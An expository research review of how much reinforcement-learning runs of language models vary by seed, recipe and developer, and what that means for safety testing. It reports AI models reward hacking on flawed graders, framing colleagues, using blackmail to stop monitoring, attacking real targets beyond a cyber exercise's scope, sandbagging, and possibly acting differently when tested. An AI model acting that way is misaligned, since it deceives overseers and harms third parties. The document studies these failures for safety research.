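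The bound is the highest share of divergent runs that fits the data, and the best guess is lower. If we start by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the chance that the next run differs after *n* matching runs is 1/(*n* + 2), or 20 percent after three. Experience with other recipes can justify a smaller figure. The eight sets of repeated runs tabulated earlier contain 26 runs, and none had a wildly unusual average score. If the same share of runs diverged under all eight recipes, the bound would be about 11 percent. But this figure covers only test scores, and it would be too low if researchers tend to leave failed runs out of their papers.

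### When an average hides two groups

A standard deviation from a few runs can be badly misleading if outcomes fall into two groups. Imagine a recipe whose models cheat on about 2 percent of tasks in 99 runs out of 100, and on 52 percent of tasks in the other run. Within each group the standard deviation is 1 point. If *σ* is the standard deviation within a group and *d* is the distance between the groups, the overall variance is

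$$s^2 = \sigma^2 + q(1-q)\,d^2 = 1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 = 25.75$$

The true standard deviation is therefore 5.1 points. Three runs would miss the smaller group 97 percent of the time, and the researchers would then report a standard deviation of about 1. On a bell curve with that figure, a model that cheats on 52 percent of tasks would be 50 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible. Even the correct figure of 5.1 would be misleading, because it suggests that many models cheat on 5 to 10 percent of tasks when none do.

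*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a split like this in an unusual kind of RL that rewarded answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. The eight runs started from a half-trained version of OLMo-2, an open 7B model, that solved 13.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. Four runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The average gain over all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four ended, on average, within about six points of where they started.

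They also trained the same model on a fixed store of answers written by an earlier version of it, again with random rewards. The average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, but one run reached 80 percent. Without that run, the average gain would have been less than half a point. Someone who had done only three of the 16 runs would have had an 81 percent chance of missing the run that reached 80 percent.

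Mao and colleagues suggest that random rewards sometimes reinforce, by chance, a useful way of working that the model already has. Informative rewards push every run in roughly the same direction, so splits this stark should be less common in ordinary RL. Seeds can still matter a lot when the base model can barely do the task. A slightly earlier version of OLMo-2 solved 2.5 percent of the problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, four runs from that model had final scores ranging from 61.5 to 90.5 percent.

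Few researchers have trained enough copies of a language model to see the whole distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing required by taking a finished 0.5B model, resetting its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and training it again on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format. At 10 percent, one group was still near zero, while another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 percent, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better.

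The two groups at 10 percent also appear in the loss, which varies continuously, so they weren't created by marking answers simply right or wrong. Runs of a 1.5B model split in the same way at lower proportions of questions, so the split seems to appear when a model has barely enough capacity or data to learn something. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single run, or the average of a few, will probably land near the most common outcome. Their experiment didn't use RL, and resetting layers adds randomness that runs from one intact base model don't have. Ordinary pretraining looks less variable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

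### How luck in sampling could split runs

Because RL can reinforce only what a model has already produced, a very rare behaviour could divide runs into those that stumble on it and those that never do. If each sample has a probability *p* of showing the behaviour, the chance that it turns up at least once in *N* samples is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and *N* at 100,000, about 63 percent of runs will sample the behaviour at least once. If it earns a high reward, training can then amplify it in those runs but not in the other 37 percent, which never sample it. A KL penalty gives all runs the same optimum but doesn't prevent this difference.

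The chance that a run finds the cheat depends heavily on the length of training. The same behaviour would turn up in 1 percent of runs that draw 1,000 samples, about 10 percent of runs that draw 10,000, and practically all runs that draw a million. Long runs could therefore agree because they have all found the cheat, while short trial runs could agree because none has, giving a developer false confidence about the full-length run.

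A cheat that turns up once may still not be reinforced. The push an attempt gets depends on how far its score exceeds the average for its task. If a cheat earns full marks where the other 15 attempts fail, it gets a push of about +0.94. If the other 15 solve the problem honestly, the push is zero, and the discovery has no direct effect. Luck therefore affects both whether the model tries a cheat and whether it does so on a problem hard enough for the cheat to score above average.

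*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs on this question, with 325 RL runs under 33 recipes. The runs trained models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems that had a known flaw in the grading. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploited the flaw. Onset varied substantially between repeats of the same recipe, and models that cheated more before training did not always reach it sooner.

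Deng and colleagues randomly split the ten runs of each of eight recipes into two groups of five, then used the median onset of cheating in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5 percent. It was 45 percent for one recipe, which left the problems most prone to cheating until last. Variation in timing matters because training has to stop at some point. If one run would begin cheating at step 120 and another at step 180, stopping both at step 150 gives one model that mostly cheats and another that doesn't.

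Raising the number of attempts per problem could make cheating start earlier, as expected if discovering a cheat depends partly on luck. Putting easy problems first could do the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions are left to compete with cheats the model has already found.

Showing that divergent runs are rare would take a lot of computing time. A single run of the 4B model took about 49 processor-hours, so the 59 runs needed for a 5 percent bound would take roughly 2,900, and the 299 needed for a 1 percent bound nearly 15,000. Each of the 32B runs by Zheng and colleagues took more than 11,000 processor-hours, so even 59 repeats would take about 660,000.

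Simulation takes less compute than more training runs. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to simulate each 4B recipe 100 times. The simulations predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3 percent, which was lower than the error from five real runs. But such a simulator tracks only the categories of behaviour its designers chose, in this case correct answers, cheats and everything else. A kind of divergence that never occurred in the ten original runs would not appear in the simulations.

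### Runs that learn to cheat and runs that don't

Whether a model discovers a cheat during training could affect much more than how it writes code. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They did five runs per condition starting from this model and four per condition starting from an altered version, described below. They then scored the models on ten measures of misalignment, including deceiving users, helping with clearly harmful requests and framing a human colleague for misconduct.

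Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, with no such rise in runs that never learned to. By the end, the hacking models were cheating on nearly every attempt. Some of the non-hacking models could not have cheated, because Jose and Stastny trained them on a repaired version of the problems. Still, the results suggest that two runs of the same recipe could produce models with quite different characters if chance decides whether a run finds a cheat and learning the cheat makes a model worse in unrelated situations. The hints would have made the cheat easier to find than usual, so chance could matter more when developers give none.

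The link between cheating and wider misalignment also depended on how the models were trained. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but ended up about as well behaved as models that hadn't. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect earlier in training by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Nearly every RL run that started from it was cheating within 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs from the original model.

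The documents made the eventual misalignment worse. The four hacking runs that started from the document-trained model had combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five that started from the original. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the real division gave the largest difference, so a difference that large would arise by chance with a probability of 1/126, or 0.008. Some of the gap existed before RL, because the documents alone made the model far more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Excluding the blackmail test from the scores, RL raised the average by 0.134 for the document-trained model and by 0.033 for the original.

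The difference between the two starting models was large compared with the difference between seeds, but within each group the worst run still scored 44 to 49 percent higher than the best. Four or five runs are enough to show a difference this clear between group averages, but far too few to show whether one run in a hundred would score 0.9.

Jose and Stastny also warn about a common way of calculating error bars. If researchers pool all the test answers from several runs and treat each answer as independent, they can underestimate how much runs vary. For *n* runs with *m* answers each, the variance of the overall average is

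$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{nm}$$

Collecting more answers per run shrinks only the second term. With five runs of 100 answers each, an average of 30 percent bad answers, and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the pooled method gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but the correct figure is 4.9. Even 10,000 answers per run would reduce it only to about 4.5. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the same problem with their Greek-language models, whose scores varied between training seeds by roughly twice as much as the usual error bar implied. To avoid this problem, Jose and Stastny repeated their main comparisons with one score per run, and the differences held up.

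### How much one run in a hundred would matter

The true share of divergent runs for frontier recipes is unknown. If it were 1 percent, the chance that 200 runs include at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

At 0.1 percent it would be 18 percent. No set of three or five matching runs can tell these cases apart.

Developers train far fewer than 200 frontier models a year, however. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast about 7 new models a year trained with at least a third of the computing power used for the largest model, and about 15 with at least a tenth, though with wide uncertainty. If 1 percent of runs diverged, there would be a 14 percent chance of at least one divergent model among 15, and at 15 a year it would take more than 13 years to reach 200. The risk may be higher than these counts suggest, because developers also complete runs that they never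 release, and a divergent model could do harm while only its developer was using it.

The chance of releasing a divergent model also depends on how developers choose between runs. Suppose a company trains five models from one recipe and releases the one with the highest score. If divergent runs score higher because they exploit a flaw in the grading, the company will release a divergent model whenever at least one of the five diverges. If each run has a 1 percent chance of diverging, the released model then has a 4.9 percent chance of being divergent. If divergence instead lowers the score, as when a run collapses, the same policy makes releasing a divergent model much less likely.

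The strongest reason to care about rare runs is that a company can run a vast number of copies of one finished model. Copying doesn't change the chance that the training run diverged, but every copy shares the result. If 1 percent of runs diverged and developers could train a million assistants separately, about 10,000 would be bad, and the other 990,000 could help catch them. With a million copies of one model, there is a 99 percent chance that none is bad and a 1 percent chance that all are. The expected number of bad assistants is the same, but if the one model diverged, there would be no good copies to notice the problem.

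### Which divergent runs screening would catch

Developers sometimes give up a finished model because of test results. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had been expected to launch it in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Neither account suggests that the model was an unlucky run of a good training recipe, and the fault could equally have been in the recipe.

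If tests catch 90 percent of divergent models and developers replace each failure with a fresh run, a 1 percent divergence rate falls to about 0.1 percent among released models. But developers who train only one model have no other runs to compare it with. They can tell whether it falls below a fixed standard, but not whether it is unusual for its training recipe.

Screening works best on behaviour that is frequent and easy to recognise. A run that collapses is obvious from its scores. Anyone who checks a model's solutions would easily notice if it cheated on nearly every programming problem, as Jose and Stastny's models did. Deng and colleagues note that developers can often detect reward hacking even where they struggle to prevent it. Developers can also catch it before a run ends. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues used their simulator to order the training problems, which delayed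 the onset of hacking by 97 percent on average compared with standard orderings. The delay gave the model more time to learn honestly before developers would have to stop the run.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of conversations like those in the test, 1,000 test conversations will almost certainly include an example. If it misbehaves in 1 conversation in 10,000, the same test has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one, although ten million conversations with users would include about 1,000. Testers may also miss behaviour that occurs only in situations they didn't think to test, or that a model suppresses when it detects a test.

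## Can runs that behave alike hide dispositions that tests miss?

Runs that match on every test may be less alike than they look, because they could still behave differently in situations the tests leave out. They could also all share a bad disposition that no test has triggered, which would make them look safer than they are.

### Equal scores from different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93 percent of questions on average.

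McCoy and colleagues then used questions designed to catch models that assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using this shortcut would correctly label "Finally she turned back to him" as implying "She turned to him", but would wrongly label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions that swapped subject and object like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would score 50.

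The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Even if swapped sentences had made up 1 percent of its questions, a 66-point gap on them would have changed the overall score by only 0.66 points. The disagreement was also fairly narrow, since the models were reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories of new questions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general problem a name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Such models may follow different rules, and nothing in training decides between them. D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem by training models with different seeds and testing them on altered data (± standard deviation between runs):

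| Models | Ordinary pictures | Pixelated pictures | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained from scratch | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 9.1% ± 0.8 |
| 30 larger classifiers, fine-tuned from one pretrained network | 86.2% ± 0.1 | 55.5% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |

The second row is the closer parallel to RL fine-tuning, and it shows that the problem remains even when runs share a starting point. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also did little to predict which models would do best on the altered ones, so a developer who kept the highest-scoring run could not count on it being the most robust.

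D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and compared two of them in detail. The two models' risk estimates were about equally reliable on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed markedly on images from a fifth type.

More recent work on language models has similar findings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which models that differed only in their training seed had nearly equal accuracy but generalised differently. Even within a single test, models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

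### Does RL leave hidden differences?

*Why2Speak*, by Mendi and Bent, reports some of the few RL results on this question. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation, reasons in writing, and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. To test whether its decisions depended on the content of this reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, or replaced it with neutral text of the same length, and counted how many decisions changed.

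Before RL, 27.7 percent of decisions changed when the model kept half of its reasoning, compared with 40.3 percent when it had only neutral text. The 12.6-point gap measures how much the content of the reasoning mattered. Mendi and Bent then trained the model with three seeds for each of two rewards, one for correct decisions alone and one that added a bonus when a decision depended on the reasoning.

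| Reward | Gap with seed 1 | Gap with seed 2 | Gap with seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions, plus the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

A negative gap means decisions changed more often when the model kept half of its real reasoning than when it had only neutral text. Each gap was statistically significant, so noise from the test questions is unlikely to explain the change of sign. A developer who planned to monitor the model by reading its reasoning could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the content mattered, depending on the seed.

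The difference between the runs would count as hidden only if they also matched on the task itself. Mendi and Bent report one task score for each reward, not one for each seed, so it is unclear whether the three runs trained for accuracy matched. The result shows that an important trait can vary between RL runs, but not that it varied between runs with equal scores.

The accuracy reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches a decision, which may be why the trait varied. With the bonus, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 9.1 to 2.4 points. This fits the idea that runs agree most on what their reward measures, but with three runs per reward, a difference in spread that large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. RL also barely changed the model's task performance, so these runs may not predict the results of recipes that teach a model more.

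### Dispositions that every run shares

All 100 BERT models got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary questions wrong. If each model had missed a random 16 percent of the questions, there would almost certainly have been no question that all 100 missed. Some of the 526 questions had faulty answer keys, while others required counting or everyday knowledge, such as how long a forearm is. Comparing the models would not have exposed these errors, because their answers agreed.

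Training data can directly cause a flaw that all runs share. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so we should expect every run to learn to use them. A flaw in an RL reward could have the same effect.

Runs can also inherit a disposition from their base model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Models fine-tuned from the same base model tended to rely on stereotypes to a similar degree.

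### What five passes are worth

Bayes' rule shows how little agreement between runs says about a shared disposition. Suppose there is a probability *π* that a recipe gives every run some bad disposition, and that otherwise no run has it. Runs without the disposition always pass a certain test. If *a* is the chance that all the tested runs would pass despite having the disposition, then after they pass,

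$$P(\text{disposition}\mid\text{all pass}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose *π* is 10 percent and a model with the disposition passes the test nine times in ten. If five such runs always pass or fail together, *a* is 0.9 and the probability of the disposition falls only to 9.1 percent, the same as after testing one run. If they pass independently, *a* is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the probability falls to 6.2 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for better tests.

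| Chance that a model with the disposition passes | After one run passes | After five pass, if they pass or fail together | After five pass, if they pass independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | about 0.0001% |

Runs that share a disposition will pass or fail together if it appears only in certain situations. For example, if models steal only when they control a bank account, every run will pass a test that involves no money. The runs' results are more likely to be independent when misbehaviour depends on random sampling. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, at one common sampling setting, models gave different safety verdicts across attempts at 19.4 percent of prompts. Even then, if every run has the same disposition, testing five runs once each is no more informative than testing one run five times.

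If only 10 percent of models with the disposition would pass a better test, a single pass lowers the probability to 1.1 percent. The weak test would take about 22 independent passes to lower it that far.

### When answers and actions disagree

Some tests ask a model whether an action would be acceptable. An incident in July 2026 suggests how a whole set of runs might pass such a test and still behave badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was evaluating Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 attempts. A tester who looked at only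 one attempt would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, its answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

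When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of the six, the evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with some wordings of the question.

AISI tested finished models and did not retrain them with new seeds, so its replays are not evidence about run-to-run variance. They do show that questioning a model and observing its actions can lead to opposite conclusions about it. If every run of a training recipe had the same mismatch, a developer who only asked questions would get the right answers from all of them and miss the mismatch.

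### Is a hidden disposition unfalsifiable?

A disposition is what a model would do in some situation, so one that no situation could bring out would never do any harm. The concern is about situations that could arise in use but not in testing. A sceptic might reply that a disposition nobody can elicit is unfalsifiable, because someone can always say that the danger lies in a situation nobody has tried. This is a fair criticism of anyone whose estimate of the danger never falls, however many tests a model passes.

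Researchers can check claims about such situations if the claims are specific enough. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour explicitly and then designing tests that could prove the statement wrong. "The model is safe" is too vague for this, but "the model follows the same rules whether or not it thinks anyone is watching" is not. Three kinds of check could then provide evidence in either direction:

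| Check | Evidence for a hidden disposition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider tests | Behaviour turns bad when one feature of the situation changes | Behaviour stays good in situations that exposed the disposition in other models |
| Interpretability | Changing an internal feature switches the bad behaviour on or off | A method that finds the feature in models known to have the disposition doesn't find it in this one |
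| Planted dispositions | A planted disposition survives training in runs that pass the usual tests | Training removes it, or the usual tests reliably catch it |

With any of these, a bad result would indicate a shared disposition if it appeared in every run, or a hidden difference if it appeared in only some.

#### Wider tests

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of samples, so the incident was part of a wider pattern. Two of the eight models tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never did. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising tests.

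Developers can also search records of what models have already done. Anthropic did this after discovering four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed other kinds of bad behaviour.

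#### Looking inside the models

Studying a network's internal workings, as interpretability researchers do, could reveal a disposition before any test triggers it. For example, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT separated the models that relied on the word-matching shortcut from those that used grammar. Checking for these barriers could therefore have revealed two groups that the ordinary scores did not distinguish.

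A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier used to predict something about a model from its internal activity. Mendi and Bent used probes to predict whether their model would speak or stay silent, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the model reasoned, a probe scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 scored by a classifier given only the text of the conversation. After the reasoning, a probe scored 0.98. Mendi and Bent warn that information found at that stage may come from what the model has just written. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects.

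Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues tried this on models with emergent misalignment, which earlier researchers had linked to a similar internal direction across training datasets. Removing a model's own misalignment direction made it misbehave less, but removing the direction found in another model, trained on insecure code from the same starting base model, made it misbehave more. A detector built for one bad disposition may therefore be unreliable for detecting another.

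#### Planting a disposition on purpose

Researchers can train a model to have a bad disposition and then see whether testers find it. AISI used this general kind of exercise, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Such exercises can estimate how often a model with the disposition passes a test, which is the number used in the Bayes calculation. If a test catches 18 of 20 models with a planted disposition, such a model passes about 10 percent of the time, so one clean result is quite reassuring. A clean result provides very little reassurance if the test catches only 2 of 20.

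The same approach could test whether RL runs can share a disposition that the usual tests miss. Researchers would plant a disposition in a base model, repeat the same RL recipe with several seeds, and check whether it survived in models that scored well and passed those tests. If it survived in every run, that would show that agreement between runs doesn't guarantee safety. If RL removed it every time, there would be less reason to worry about that kind of inherited disposition under that recipe.

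*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers gave models known bad dispositions and then trained them to be more consistent. On average, this reduced reward hacking by 9.1 percentage points but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 4.2 points. One version of the method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly a fifth of them. So further training can weaken a planted disposition in most runs and strengthen it in others.

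A planted disposition may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, because researchers choose what to plant and usually make it strong enough to measure. A high detection rate is therefore mainly evidence that the tests can find dispositions similar to the planted ones.

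## Do models from different developers fall in the same cluster?

Repeated runs of one training recipe usually produce similar models, but several companies, each with its own base models, data and rewards, will build the AI systems of the next few years. How alike their models are depends on the trait. Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes and often give similar answers to open-ended questions. They differ much more in how readily they guess and in whether learning to cheat on one kind of task makes them behave badly elsewhere.

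### Splitting the variance by developer

The earlier split of variance between seeds and recipes treated all recipes alike. But two recipes from one company usually have a lot in common, such as pretraining data and the rules that graders follow. Write *d* for the developer and *r* for the recipe. The variance of a trait *x* then has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid r,d)\big]}_{\text{seed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x\mid r,d]\mid d)\big]}_{\text{recipe}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid d]\big)}_{\text{developer}}$$

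As an invented example, suppose the percentage of conversations in which a model misleads the user has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds of one recipe, 4 points between recipes of one developer, and 10 points between the averages of different developers. The total variance is 1² + 4² + 10² = 117. Differences between seeds account for less than 1 percent of it, differences between recipes for about 14 percent, and differences between developers for about 85 percent.

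A forecaster's uncertainty should depend on what they know. The standard deviation is 1 point for someone who knows the recipe and its average, 4.1 points (√17) for someone who knows only the developer, and 10.8 points (√117) for someone who knows neither.

Training one recipe with more seeds would barely improve an estimate of the average across all developers. The estimate's typical error would be 10.8 points after 25 runs of one recipe, compared with 5.4 points after testing one model from each of four developers.

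Researchers would need runs with several seeds of several recipes at several companies to measure all three parts for a real trait. Companies rarely publish repeated runs of their largest models, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons in which several factors differ at once.

### One experiment, three teams

Three teams have studied whether a model that learns reward hacking during RL also starts to misbehave in other situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that it does. The researchers gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on all of the team's misalignment tests, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.

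Outsiders could not repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic had not released the model or the tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at AISI with open models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). The training tasks were competitive programming problems with three known flaws in the grading.

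In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway at most settings of the KL penalty. Misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent and appeared mainly in two tests, one on disrupting a monitoring system and one on framing a colleague. In the four runs the team identified as the worst, the combined misalignment score was between 4.0 and 6.4 percent.

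In another version, the prompt said nothing about the flaws, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. The team ran each model with two seeds. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either. Whether a model learned to cheat therefore varied with the starting model but not with the seed. The developer may not explain this difference, because the Olmo models entered the experiment straight after pretraining, while the GPT-OSS models were finished reasoning models.

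Seeds had a much larger effect on how the Olmo models behaved afterwards. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the test on framing a colleague. The version with both documents and a prompt resulted from a setting error.

| Starting model | Source of information about the flaws | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | documents | 65 | 39 |
| Olmo 7B | documents and prompt | 44 | 71 |
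| Olmo 32B | documents | 25 | 15 |

For Olmo 7B, the two seeds differed by 26 points in one version and 27 in the other. Adding the prompt raised their average only from 52 to 57.5 percent. On this trait, changing the seed had more effect than changing the recipe, which is the reverse of the invented example.

Differences between seeds account for roughly a third of the variance across the two sizes of Olmo trained on documents alone. The variance between seeds is 338 for the 7B model and 50 for the 32B model, an average of 194. The variance between the two models' averages is 512, but seed differences would produce about 97 of that, which leaves 415 for the models. The seed share is therefore 194 out of a total of 609. This estimate is very crude because it uses only two seeds of each of two models. Golechha and colleagues also chose by hand which saved version of most runs to test, so some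 of the spread may come from that choice.

The KL penalty seemed to matter too. With a higher penalty, models more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and the team saw less misalignment elsewhere. They did not claim that the penalty caused this, because they had not repeated the comparison with more seeds.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without giving them documents or hints. Both models discovered the flaws fairly easily during training, whereas Anthropic had reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such cheats unaided. The tasks were also more varied than AISI's, and many of the cheats worked on only some of them.

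Both models learned to cheat often, and they also cheated on some new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, while Kimi was never that explicit. Yet their scores stayed close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except on the monitoring test, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating terrible and evil, so that a model would have to defy it to earn its reward. Cheating dipped briefly and then returned, but the models still did not misbehave elsewhere.

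| Team | Starting models | Source of information about the flaws | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | documents or prompt | strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | documents, prompt or both | uneven, mostly in two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | discovery during training | almost none |

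The teams used different base models, tasks, training methods and graders, so the table can't show which difference mattered. The best comparison is GPT-OSS 120b, which two teams used. In AISI's experiment, it did not learn to cheat from the documents alone, but it did when a prompt also described the flaws. On Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks, it learned to cheat easily without the documents or such a prompt. So for this base model, the rest of the training setup determined whether it cheated at all.

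Yudelson and Ivanov considered several explanations for the lack of wider misalignment. Both of their models can develop it, since they did when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour instead of trained with RL. Synthetic documents might prepare a model to connect cheating with bad character, but Anthropic also got the effect with prompts alone. The training may have been too weak. It is also possible that a model that learns many different cheats acquires separate tricks, while one that learns only one or two simple cheats comes to act like a cheat in general. This would fit the pattern, but they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

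Commenters suggested that Claude models behave more consistently across situations than open models do, so a change in one situation spreads further. If so, Anthropic trains for a trait that makes this failure more likely. But Jose and Stastny's Llama models also became more misaligned as they learned to cheat, so the effect is not unique to Anthropic's models. Another commenter said that other people had tried and failed to produce the effect through RL and had not published their results, so the published studies may overstate how often it occurs.

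The tests also differed. Golechha and colleagues found that some of the original graders marked confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. They switched to a single stricter grader and dropped two of the six tests from their results. Some of the apparent gap between their models and Anthropic's could therefore come from the grading.

### The same RL on different base models

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same training method to two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each with several kinds of reward, including rewards for correct answers and random rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 mathematics problems and on a set of logic puzzles.

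| Test and reward | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers rewarded | 40.8 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Mathematics, random rewards | 40.8 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 26.8 |
| Logic puzzles, correct answers rewarded | 27.2 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 76.0 |
| Logic puzzles, random rewards | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 69.2 |

Rewards for correct answers helped both Qwen and Llama, but the gain in mathematics was about five times as large for Qwen. Random rewards helped Qwen in mathematics and hurt Llama. A researcher who had studied only Qwen could have concluded that accurate rewards hardly matter.

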